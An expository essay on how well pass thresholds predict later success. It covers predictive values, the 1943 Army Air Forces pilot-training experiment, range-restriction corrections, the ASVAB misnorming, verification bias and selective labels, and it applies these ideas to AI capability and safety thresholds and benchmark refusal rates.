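# How Well a Past Pass Threshold Predicts Later Success: Missing Non-Qualifiers, Cuts Chosen Afterwards, and AI Benchmarks

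## What the success rate of those who passed leaves out

A pass threshold, or cut, is the lowest score that counts as passing a test. Universities set cuts for admission, and employers set them for hiring. Doctors can use a cut on a blood measurement to separate patients who need further tests from those who can go home. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use cuts to decide when a new model is capable enough to need extra protection and whether it is safe enough to release. All of them use the score to predict something they can't know until later, such as whether a student will graduate or whether a model will do harm after release.

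A high success rate among those who passed a test does not prove that the test works. If most applicants would have succeeded anyway, choosing among them at random would also produce a high rate. Telling a useful test from random selection requires some information about the people who did not pass. People who defend a cut usually cite the success rate of those who passed, which is easy to collect because institutions keep track of the people they admit.

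### The four groups

Candidates who reach the cut are qualifiers, and the rest are non-qualifiers. Some of each later succeed and some fail, which makes four groups. Each letter stands for the number of people in one group.

| | Later succeeded | Later failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifiers | a | b |
| Non-qualifiers | c | d |

Most of what anyone could want to know about a cut is a ratio of these numbers:

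- The base rate is the share of everyone tested who later succeed: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- The success rate among qualifiers is a / (a + b). Among non-qualifiers it is c / (c + d).
- Sensitivity is the share of eventual successes that the test passed: a / (a + c).
- Specificity is the share of eventual failures that the test failed: d / (b + d).

The usual advertised record uses only a and b. Medical researchers call it the positive predictive value, reading "success" as "has the disease" and "pass" as "tested positive". Their negative predictive value, d / (c + d), is the share of non-qualifiers who failed. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, stresses that researchers calculate sensitivity by taking people who have the disease and looking at how they tested, but calculate predictive values by taking people with a given test result and looking at how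 many have the disease. Sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values can't be worked out from one another alone, so Trevethan wants researchers to report all four, together with the sample they came from.

Suppose 100 candidates take a test. Twenty pass, and 16 of those 20 later succeed, so the organisers can report a success rate of 80%. To tell whether passing predicts success, we also need the success rate of the 80 candidates who did not pass. If 64 of them succeed, their rate is also 80%, and the test selected candidates no better than a random draw would have. If only 8 succeed, their rate is 10%, and candidates who passed were eight times as likely to succeed. The table adds a case in between.

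| | 64 non-qualifiers succeed | 24 non-qualifiers succeed | 8 non-qualifiers succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among qualifiers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate among non-qualifiers | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Base rate | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 40% | 67% |
| Specificity | 80% | 93% | 95% |

The organisers advertise the top row, which is the same in every column. Specificity can also be misleading, since the useless test scored 80% only because it was strict. A test that passes a random fifth of the candidates will pass about a fifth of the future successes and turn away about four fifths of the future failures, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100%. For an informative test, the sum must be higher. A test can also do worse than random selection. If 72 of the 80 non-qualifiers (90%) had succeeded, the organisers would have done better to choose from below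 the cut, but they could still have advertised the 80% success rate of those who passed.

People who hear that most of those who passed succeeded also tend to infer that most of those who succeeded had passed. The first claim is about the 20 qualifiers and is true in every column. The second is about everyone who succeeded, so it depends on how many non-qualifiers did. If 8 did, it is right, since 16 of the 24 successful people had passed. If 64 did, it is badly wrong, since only 16 of 80 had. It is also wrong in the middle column, where the test is a good one (80% of qualifiers succeeded, against 30% of non-qualifiers) but 24 of the 40 successful people had not passed. Logicians call this mistake the confusion of the inverse. Trevethan's example is that a dog is likely to have four legs, but an animal with four legs is not especially likely to be a dog.

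The success rate among qualifiers equals sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the share of candidates who passed. In the right-hand column, that is 0.67 × 0.24 / 0.20, or 0.80. The success rate among qualifiers and the sensitivity are equal only when the share who pass equals the base rate, so they must differ when there are fewer places than people who would succeed. With 20 places and 80 such people, everyone who passes a perfect test succeeds, but the test passes only a quarter of those who would succeed.

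Published medical studies show gaps as wide as those in the invented examples. In one that Trevethan cites, on peripheral artery disease (a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs), everyone who tested positive had the disease. Yet the test detected only 45% of the people who had it, and 47% of those who tested negative had it too. In a study of shoulder pain, the test detected 96% of the people with the condition but was also positive for nearly everyone else. As a result, only 15% of those who tested positive had the condition, compared with 10% of those who tested negative.

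A success rate measured in one group of candidates may also not hold in the next. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, while predictive values change with the base rate. If the informative test from the right-hand column were given to 1,000 new candidates of whom only 24 would succeed, it would pass 16 of the 24, as before, but also about 51 of the 976 who would fail. The success rate among qualifiers would drop from 80% to about 24%, with no change in the test. Trevethan is reluctant to treat even sensitivity and specificity as fixed, because they depend on how strict the cut is and on who was in the sample. That caution seems right wherever the candidates change from year to year, as AI models do.

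### Three ways a record misleads

The most common problem is that nobody counts the non-qualifiers. Often nobody can, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job. In a review of research on decision making, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) described a formal model of how this affects the person choosing. When most candidates would have done well anyway, that person sees mostly successes however good or bad the choices are, and can become confident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. Being chosen may also help people succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. They do tip well, which seems to confirm his judgement, but the better service may be the reason. He could find out by giving bad service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service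 to some he expects to tip poorly, but this might cost him money.

Occasionally the missing numbers become available by accident. Late in the 1979 admissions round, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 extra students. The school had already rejected them, largely on impressions from interviews in which interviewers asked whatever they liked. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that, after medical school and one postgraduate year, the students initially accepted and those initially rejected showed no meaningful differences in drop-out, academic or clinical performance, or honours. Until then the school could have accurately cited the success of the students it chose, without knowing that these rejected applicants would do as well. The comparison covers only 50 of the applicants the school turned away, but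 for them the interviews predicted success about as well as the lottery in the invented example. Institutions rarely run such a comparison on purpose, though the US Army Air Forces did so with trainee pilots during the Second World War.

A success rate can also mislead if someone chose the cut after seeing the outcomes. An analyst who has both scores and results can try different cuts until the group above one looks impressive, and by chance alone some cut will usually look better than the rest. The success rate above that cut is accurate for the old candidates but likely too high as a forecast for new ones, unless the analyst corrects for the search or tests the cut on people whose data wasn't used to choose it.

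A test score also depends partly on luck, such as a good guess or a set of questions that happened to suit the candidate, and people who score above a high cut have on average been luckier than most. If they sat the test again, they would tend to score closer to the average, an effect statisticians call regression toward the mean. Repeated attempts increase the role of luck. A pass that is the best of ten attempts is weaker evidence of ability than a pass on the first attempt, and an employer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which it was.

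### Capability thresholds and safety thresholds in AI

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says it will add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published. One example is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose policy at the time set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all tying stronger security and deployment controls to such thresholds.

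A safety threshold is a test result that a model must meet before its developer treats it as acceptably safe, such as refusing a certain share of harmful requests. Meeting a safety threshold clears a model for use, unlike reaching a capability threshold, which leads to more restrictions.

The more serious mistake is therefore in a different cell of the four-group table. For a capability threshold, "success" means that a model proves able to do serious harm. The worse error is group c, the dangerous models that scored below the cut, because the developer releases them without the extra safeguards. Group b, the harmless models above the cut, costs money and irritates users. A developer who wants few models in group c needs high sensitivity. The counterpart of the advertised 80%, the share of models above the cut that were dangerous, does not directly measure that error.

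With a safety threshold, success means causing no serious harm in use, so the worse error is now group b, the models that passed and then did harm. The most relevant measure is specificity, the share of harmful models that the test stops. The success rate among qualifiers does reflect this error, since a rate of 80% would mean that one in five models that passed had done serious harm. But it would not show that the test helped, because the models it held back might have had the same success rate if they had been released.

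One score can serve both purposes. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A low score on a test of dangerous ability thus worked as a safety clearance, and a test that failed to detect the ability would have cleared a dangerous model without those safeguards.

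Failing an easy biology test may be stronger evidence about a model's risk than passing one. Anthropic (2026) reported, when it published the third version of its policy, that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not regard those passes as a strong argument that the risk is high either. In such uncertain cases it has added the safeguards as a precaution. Trevethan's account of screening tests helps explain this difference. When a test is extremely sensitive, a negative result is good evidence that the condition is absent, while a positive result may mean little. An easy biology test plausibly works this way, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be much help to a weapon maker, while a model that passes may or may not be. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of these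 tests against actual weapon-making, though, so the argument rests on judgement about what such work requires.

The waiter's problem also applies here. If a developer adds safeguards to every model that crosses a capability threshold and no disaster follows, we can't tell from the record whether the safeguards worked or the models were never dangerous.

Safety thresholds also have a base-rate problem, because a pass rate depends on which questions the testers chose, while harm in use also depends on how often people ask such things. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. They found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, often presented as if they were probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful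 requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it would have passed a 95% threshold on both. After the adjustment, the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

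## The wartime pilot experiment and the theory of selection tests

An employer considering a test wants to know what share of the people who pass it will succeed in the job. In the 1930s, psychologists usually answered with a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and later performance. It is 0 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. Most hiring tests had validities between .20 and .50, which the standard interpretation made look nearly worthless. By a common index of "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), a test with a validity (r) of .50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one.

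Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this assessment far too gloomy. The index measures how precisely a test predicts each person's performance, but an employer mostly needs to pick a group in which more people do well. The success rate in that group depends on the test's validity, the base rate, and the share of applicants the employer hires. Taylor and Russell, who worked for the Western Electric Company, published tables that give the success rate for combinations of these three values.

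### Working out an entry in the tables

Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well, the test has a validity of .50, and the employer takes the 30% with the highest scores. The tables assume that scores and performance both follow bell curves and that performance rises in a straight line with score, with the same scatter at every score. If an applicant scores x standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average, the chance of success is Φ(rx / √(1 − r²)), where r is the validity and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. With r = .50, that is Φ(0.577x). Splitting the chosen 30% into three equal groups gives a good approximation of their overall success rate.

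| Applicants, by test score | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 84% |
| Next 10% | 1.04 | 73% |
| Next 10% | 0.68 | 65% |

The average of the last column is 74%, the figure in the tables. The tables don't give the success rate of rejected applicants, but we can calculate it. Of every 100 applicants, 50 would succeed, and 22 of those are among the 30 the employer chooses. The other 28 are among the 70 rejected, so 40% of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded. The test identifies only 22 of the 50 who would succeed, a sensitivity of 44%.

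The next table keeps the validity at .50 and changes the other two quantities. Each entry is the success rate among qualifiers.

| Base rate | Top 5% pass | Top 20% pass | Top 50% pass | Top 80% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| 20% | 59% | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 67% | 57% |

So equally valid tests can have success rates of 6% or 88% among the people they select, and the test with the lower rate can even be the more useful one. If 24% of an employer's hires succeed where the base rate is 5%, the employer gets almost five times as many successes as a random draw would supply. If 88% succeed where the base rate is 50%, the employer gets less than twice as many.

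Taylor and Russell were most interested in how the share of applicants hired affects the success rate. If half the applicants could do the job, an employer who hires the top 20% on a test with a validity of .50 will see 78% of those hired succeed. An employer with a perfect test who has to hire 65% of applicants will see only 77% succeed, because there aren't enough good applicants to fill the places.

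The tables need a base rate, though, and Taylor and Russell took it from the employer's present staff, assuming that applicants resemble them. That assumption is doubtful wherever the employer has already been rejecting people by interview or dismissing those who do badly. The staff will then be better than the applicants, and the success rate read from the tables will be too high. Measuring the base rate properly requires admitting applicants regardless of their scores.

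### Sending everyone into pilot training

The US Army Air Forces did this in 1943. More than 600,000 men took its aptitude tests during the war. Applicants first took a written qualifying examination, and those who passed took a longer set of tests, some on paper and some on apparatus that measured coordination and reaction time. Psychologists combined the results into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9 designed so that the average man got 5 and only the top 4% got 9.

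Stanines seemed to predict early training results very well. Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, reports that in two early classes, only 3.7% of about a thousand men with a stanine of 9 failed the first stage of flying school for poor flying, compared with 69% of the 314 men with a stanine of 1. But most of these men had already passed the first screen, and the Air Forces soon stopped admitting low scorers, so there was less new evidence about how they would perform as the standards rose.

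In May 1943 the head of the psychology branch proposed sending about a thousand men into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Some officers objected that the selection procedures were working well and that a study that might reveal serious defects in them was unwise. Others thought such research belonged in peacetime, or that the value of the tests was already established. The Air Forces still approved the plan in June. A scoring error later gave the US military outcomes for recruits who should have failed its entrance test.

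About 40 examining boards across the country recruited the men. They offered applicants a chance to skip a college course of several months and start flying sooner, and required only that they be physically fit and have no criminal record. About half came from civilian life and half from the Army. Their average age was a little over 21, and a quarter had not finished high school. The psychologists tested everyone in the usual way, then left the stanines out of the service records that went to the flying schools. Instructors trained these men alongside ordinary cadets without knowing their scores, so they could not have favoured the high scorers. Because the men had skipped the college course, they may have found the classroom part of training harder than other cadets did.

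Of the 1,143 men who began pilot training, 265 graduated, a base rate of 23%. About 120 of the others left for physical or administrative reasons, which no aptitude test could be expected to predict. Flanagan gives the results for the highest and lowest stanines, and the middle group's results follow by subtraction.

| Pilot stanine | Men who began training | Graduates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
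| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

From late 1944 the Air Forces required a stanine of at least 7. If that cut had applied here, the 199 men in the top row would have qualified, and 57% of them graduated. Of the 944 men below the cut, 152 graduated, or 16%. A man above the cut was therefore about three and a half times as likely to become a pilot as a man below it. Someone who saw only the qualifiers' graduation rate might have thought the test predicted success little better than chance.

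The test predicted success, but most of the men who graduated would have failed it. There were 152 graduates from below the cut and 113 from above it, because nearly five times as many men scored below. Sensitivity was 43% and specificity 90%. A random draw of 199 men, the number above the cut, would have included about 46 future graduates, so selecting by the cut would have more than doubled the number of graduates. It would also have turned away 57% of the men who could do the job.

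The actual success rate of 57% is close to what Taylor and Russell's method would have forecast. The correlation between stanine and graduation was about .65. For that correlation, with the top 20% selected, the tables give success rates of 53% at a base rate of 20% and 68% at a base rate of 30%. Interpolating to a base rate of 23% gives about 58%, and slightly more for the stricter cut that the 199 men represent.

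The first screen, the qualifying examination, is harder to assess because the official reports disagree. Flanagan counts 405 men who failed the examination and went into training, of whom 46 graduated (11%). But Flanagan also says that 42% of the 1,143 men failed, or about 480, which would lower their success rate to just under 10%. In a chapter of the companion volume, DuBois's *The Classification Program* (1947), the psychologist Robert Thorndike reports that 45 of the 520 men who failed the examination graduated (9%), compared with 211 of the 751 who passed (28%). Those groups total 1,271, so they seem to include men who took the examination but never began flying. On any of these counts, roughly one in ten of the men who failed became a pilot, and those who passed were about three times as likely to.

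A rougher comparison did not require admitting anyone who had failed the tests. West Point cadets could choose pilot training without taking them. In 1942, when few ordinary aviation cadets had taken the tests either, aviation cadets failed for poor flying at nearly twice the rate of West Pointers. The gap remained in 1943 despite the qualifying examination. By 1944 the Air Forces were also rejecting men with low stanines, and aviation cadets failed at a slightly lower rate than West Pointers. This comparison supports the experiment but could not have replaced it, because West Pointers differed from other cadets in much besides testing.

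### When following the base rate gives more correct predictions

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied a different standard, under which an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate would alone. For example, a clinical psychologist who knows that 90% of patients recover can be right 90% of the time by predicting recovery for everyone. Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most published tests met this standard.

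In the pilot data, a valid cut could be less accurate than predicting failure for everybody. Of the 1,143 men, 878 did not graduate, so predicting that all would fail would have been right 77% of the time. Predicting success for qualifiers and failure for the rest would have been right for 905 men (79%) with the cut at 7, but for only 675 (59%) with the cut at 4.

| | Cut at 4 | Cut at 7 |
|---|---|---|
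| Qualifiers | 701 | 199 |
| Success rate among qualifiers | 36% | 57% |
| Success rate among non-qualifiers | 4% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 43% |
| Specificity | 49% | 90% |
| Correct predictions | 59% | 79% |
| Applicants tested per 1,000 graduates | 4,590 | 10,115 |
| Men trained per 1,000 graduates | 2,815 | 1,761 |

In the notation of the four groups, a cut makes a + d correct predictions, and predicting failure for everyone makes b + d. The cut does better only if a is larger than b, that is, if more than half the qualifiers succeed. Where success is the usual outcome, the cut should instead be compared with predicting success for everyone, and it does better only if more than half the non-qualifiers fail. The rarer the less common outcome is, the harder it is for the cut to do better. When the informative test from the invented example was given to 1,000 candidates of whom only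 24 would succeed, it made 941 correct predictions, while predicting that nobody would succeed made 976.

But an air force that predicted failure for everybody would have no pilots. Counting correct predictions gives equal weight to a wasted training place and a lost pilot, though they are rarely equally bad. The cut at 4 does badly on Meehl and Rosen's standard, but it looks very worthwhile if it would have spared the Air Forces from training 442 men and lost them 16 pilots.

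In the lowest band there were about 27 failures for each graduate, so admitting those men would have made sense only if gaining a pilot was worth more than 27 wasted training places. In the middle band the ratio was 2.7, and in the top band there were fewer failures than graduates. To get 1,000 pilots with the cut at 7, the Air Forces would have had to test about 10,000 applicants but train fewer than 1,800. With no cut, they would have needed only 4,300 applicants but would have had to train them all. A country with plenty of volunteers and few instructors would therefore prefer the cut at 7, while one running out of volunteers might well prefer no cut.

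Whether high scorers in the experiment had fewer accidents depends on the denominator. Twenty of the men had aircraft accidents during training, including five with stanines of 7 or more. Flanagan divided accidents by the number of graduates, which makes the high scorers look safer, with about 4 accidents per 100 graduates compared with 10 among lower scorers. Per 100 men who began training, the high scorers had slightly more accidents (2.5 against 1.6). Many low scorers failed before they had flown much, so hours flown would have been a better denominator than either.

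### The men the score misjudged

Fifteen men with stanines of 8 or 9 failed, and the 16 graduates in the lowest band all had stanines of 2 or 3. An Air Forces psychologist spent about three months tracing these 31 men, reading their school records and interviewing them. The psychologist hoped to find something that a new test could measure, although regression toward the mean makes some surprises of this kind inevitable.

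The high scorers who failed tended to be older than the low scorers who graduated, and more of them had married, but neither pattern held up when the psychologists checked the larger groups with middling scores. Of the 15 high scorers who failed, 12 were at least 23 years old and eight were or had been married. Of the 16 low scorers who graduated, only two were over 22 and only two were or had been married. The case studies suggested that motivation, emotional maturity and the quality of the instructor had mattered, but these were one investigator's judgements about men whose results he already knew.

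Every applicant had also had a medical interview meant to detect emotional unsuitability, but it did not help with these cases. The interviewers had rated as unsatisfactory only one of the 15 high scorers who failed, and four of the 16 low scorers who succeeded. As with the interviews at the Houston medical school, following only the applicants whom the interviewers liked would not have revealed this.

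### Why a good test looks weak among those who passed it

Suppose the Air Forces had trained only men with stanines of 7 or more and then measured how well the stanine predicted graduation. Those men would all have had similar scores, so who failed would have depended mostly on differences in motivation, instruction and luck. The correlation between score and success would have been low. This effect, called range restriction, can make a useful test look poor to the people with the most experience using it.

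Statisticians can estimate how large the correlation would have been among all applicants, if two things are true. The line that best predicts outcome from score must have the same slope for qualifiers as for everyone, and outcomes must scatter equally widely around that line. Let r be the correlation among qualifiers and R the correlation among all applicants. Write s for a standard deviation among qualifiers and S for one among all applicants, with x for the test score and y for the outcome. The two assumptions are then:

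- Equal slopes: r·s_y / s_x = R·S_y / S_x
- Equal scatter: s_y²(1 − r²) = S_y²(1 − R²)

Squaring the first equation and dividing it by the second removes the outcome's standard deviations. If U stands for S_x / s_x, the spread of applicants' scores relative to that of qualifiers' scores, what remains is R² / (1 − R²) = U²r² / (1 − r²). Solving for R gives the standard correction:

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

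If the correlation among qualifiers is .30 and applicants' scores are twice as spread out as qualifiers' scores, the correlation among all applicants, R, is 0.60 / √(0.91 + 0.36), or .53. The test is therefore a fairly strong predictor for applicants as a whole, even though it looked weak among qualifiers.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the correlation among only the pilots who qualified. The stanine had a correlation of about .64 with success in the first two stages of training. The top 17% of a bell curve has a standard deviation a little under half that of the whole, so the formula gives a reduced correlation of about .35. An analyst with data only on the qualifiers would have underrated the test by almost half.

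One purpose of the experiment was to test the correction. DuBois records that the Air Forces' statisticians wanted to check their assumptions against real results and considered some problems, such as correcting for several screenings in a row, not fully solved. The experiment let them compute each test's correlation with success both for everyone and for only the men who had passed the qualifying examination.

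That comparison involves indirect restriction, because the men were screened by one test (the examination) and the question is what happened to the validity of another. The effect depends on how closely the two are related. If k is the proportion by which screening reduces the variance (the squared standard deviation) of examination scores, the expected correlation among those who passed is

(r_xy − k·r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − k·r_xz²)(1 − k·r_yz²))

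where x is the test, y is success and z is the examination. Flanagan's comparison has 540 passers among 1,036 men, which makes k about 0.62 for a bell curve, and the examination's own correlation with success was about .50. The last column below is the result of putting these numbers into the formula. General Information was a written test and Rudder Control an apparatus test.

| Measure | Correlation with the examination | Validity, all men | Validity, men who passed | Validity the formula predicts for men who passed |
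|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Information | .63 | .46 | .35 | .33 |
| Rudder Control | .22 | .40 | .40 | .37 |
| Pilot stanine | .66 | .64 | .59 | .55 |

The formula predicts the loss of validity well. General Information overlapped heavily with the examination and lost almost a quarter of its validity, while Rudder Control overlapped little with it and lost none. The formula slightly overstates the loss in all three cases, so a correction based on it would have been somewhat too high, but the gaps are small enough to be chance. Because the examination was a mild screen that passed about half the men, these results are much weaker evidence about the severe cuts for which people most want a correction.

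### How large should the correction be?

The correction is only as accurate as the value of U. Many validity studies never recorded the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers combining studies have often used a typical U from the few that did. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that this practice has often made corrections far too large.

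Their main concern was studies that test people already in the job. The employer usually hired those people by some other method, so the test itself did not narrow the range of their scores. Suppose a firm hired the best sixth of its applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate .50 with the test. The spread of test scores would be only about 10% narrower among the people hired than among applicants. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of .30 to about .33. Using a U of 2 borrowed from firms that hired on the test would raise it to .53.

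Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of general mental ability tests from .51 to .31, and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, ranked first at .42. In a reply published in 2023, Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction among current employees can be substantial, and that when it is, uncorrected results make good tests look worse than they are. Ones and Viswesvaran also defended the higher estimates for cognitive ability tests. Sackett and colleagues answered that the effect is large only when the original hiring method is both very strict and very closely related to the test, which they consider unusual.

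In the pilot data, screening on the examination reduced the validity of the stanine by only .05, even though the two were closely related, which suggests that indirect restriction often has a modest effect. But the same screen reduced the validity of General Information by .11, and many employers screen far more strictly. Sackett and colleagues seem right that a correction derived from one kind of hiring shouldn't be applied to another, but that doesn't mean the right correction is zero. The right correction for any particular study depends on how the employer chose the people in it.

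## When those who failed are never followed up

A correction for range restriction uses the results of people who passed to estimate how everyone else would have done. Between 1976 and 1980, the US armed forces could observe this directly because a scoring error led them to enlist about 360,000 people who should have failed the entrance test.

### The recruits who should have failed

In January 1976 the forces adopted a new entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). In *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, CNA, the research organisation whose analyst found the error, describes how a Marine Corps general noticed that the latest recruits tested as the brightest ever but drill instructors found them slow. The table for converting raw scores into percentiles was wrong and placed weak recruits 15 to 17 percentile points too high. Angrist (1993), in *The "Misnorming"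 of the U.S. Military’s Entrance Examination*, dates the first signs of trouble to April 1976, but the forces did not adopt a fully corrected scale until October 1980.

*Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (Boyer, 1981) followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy in the summer of 1977. On the corrected scale, 11,200 were eligible and 1,581 were not. Men with raw scores below 31 were ineligible, and those with scores from 31 to 38 were eligible only if they had a high school diploma or its equivalent. The fairest comparison between the two groups is among high school graduates.

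| High school graduates | Number | Still serving after nearly three years | Completed skill school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 7,371 | 79% | 57% |
| Ineligible | 390 | 75% | 19% |

The test barely predicted who would stay in the Navy. Having a diploma was a better predictor, since only 55% of the eligible men without one were still serving. The test seems to have been much better at predicting who would complete skill school, the job training that most recruits attended after basic training. But the percentages in the last column include men who never started skill school, and the forces also used ASVAB scores to assign recruits to occupations. A low score could keep a man out of skill school even if he would have done well enough there.

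Boyer's figures for the whole sample suggest that this explains most of the gap. About 53% of eligible men started skill school, compared with 17% of ineligible men. Of those who started and either finished or failed, 94% of the eligible men and 90% of the ineligible men (241 of 268) graduated. The 90% may be too high for ineligible men as a whole, because the Navy presumably picked those who looked most suitable, and the 1,300 or so who never started might have failed more often. We therefore know from the accident how long low scorers stayed, but not how most of them would have done in school.

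The 87 lowest scorers did surprisingly well, with 80% still serving and 38% having completed skill school. Boyer warned that the group was small, but the records may also be wrong. The correction left the upper limit of the lowest band unchanged, because a raw score of 23 was the 9th percentile on both scales. Yet the number of men in that band rose from 13 to 87, so the two Navy files that Boyer combined must conflict for most of them. CNA's analyst also found that some recruiters had coached applicants, and correcting the scale does not fix coached scores.

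### Patients who never have the definitive test

Medical researchers face a similar problem, called verification bias. Doctors often confirm a disease with a definitive test, such as a biopsy, that they mostly give to patients who have already tested positive on a simpler one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the effect with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer.

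| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and 35 of the 60 patients without cancer had normal scans, a specificity of 58%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that fills in the missing results row by row, as in the last column. It gives a sensitivity of 67/117, or 57%, and a specificity of 91%.

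The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. If doctors ordered biopsies after normal scans mainly for patients with worrying symptoms, the rate of 5 in 40 would be too high for the other 360. Researchers can adjust for other recorded influences on who had a biopsy, but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, for example, adjusts for imaging and clinical information.

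Even when the assumption holds, the answer can depend on very few people. The corrected sensitivity would be 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer, and 100% if they had found none. One real study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case among the women checked would have cut this to 70%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only a tenth had the definitive test, most of them high scorers. The corrected estimate of the screening test's accuracy was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 patients that checked everybody.

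### What lenient judges reveal

Machine learning researchers usually call this problem selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Judges also notice things that aren't in the data, so the defendants they release may be safer than jailed defendants with identical records. An algorithm trained on released defendants could then underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

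Differences between judges help to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to return. A strict judge releases 80, and 14 fail to return. Because the judges see similar defendants, the 10 extra releases account for the 4 extra failures. About 60% of the people whom only the lenient judge would release therefore return for trial, compared with about 83% of those whom both would release. The 60% figure estimates the success rate among these non-qualifiers under the strict judge's threshold.

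We can use the same figures to test an algorithm. Of the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, the algorithm picks the 10 it rates riskiest, and we count them as jailed. If fewer than 14 of the other 80 failed to return, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

This works only for defendants about whom judges disagree. *Racial bias in bail decisions*, which uses the method to test judges for bias, therefore estimates effects for defendants near the margin of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that some defendants have almost no chance of release, such as people arrested for murder in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible for bail. The data contain no outcomes for such people, however many judges a researcher compares. The paper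 suggests that where experts almost always agree, an algorithm should be trained on their decision as if it were the outcome. That seems sensible for murder suspects, but it assumes that the experts are right, which they aren't always. The Houston medical school's interviewers, for example, turned down students who later did as well as those they preferred.

The calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example about negligence in which judges differ in accuracy as well as strictness. Out of 1,000 people, one judge finds 590 liable and another 510. The first judge finds 240 more negligent people liable than the second, but 160 fewer careful people, so the difference of 80 can't be treated as 80 borderline cases.

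### The best and worst cases

An analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible base rate and sensitivity without assuming anything about the rejected candidates. Suppose the Army Air Forces had trained only the 199 men who reached the cut of 7 in their wartime experiment, of whom 113 graduated. If trained, the other 944 might all have failed or all have graduated, so the base rate could be anything from 10% to 92%, and the sensitivity from 11% to 100%. The true figures were 23% and 43%, but the qualifiers' graduation record alone would have been consistent with an excellent test, a useless one or a harmful one.

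The range can be narrower when the question is whether to replace one way of choosing with another. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working with a small-loans company that wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose borrowers better than its loan officers. The repayment record shows which was right when the algorithm would refuse a loan that an officer approved, but there is no such record when the algorithm would approve a loan that an officer refused.

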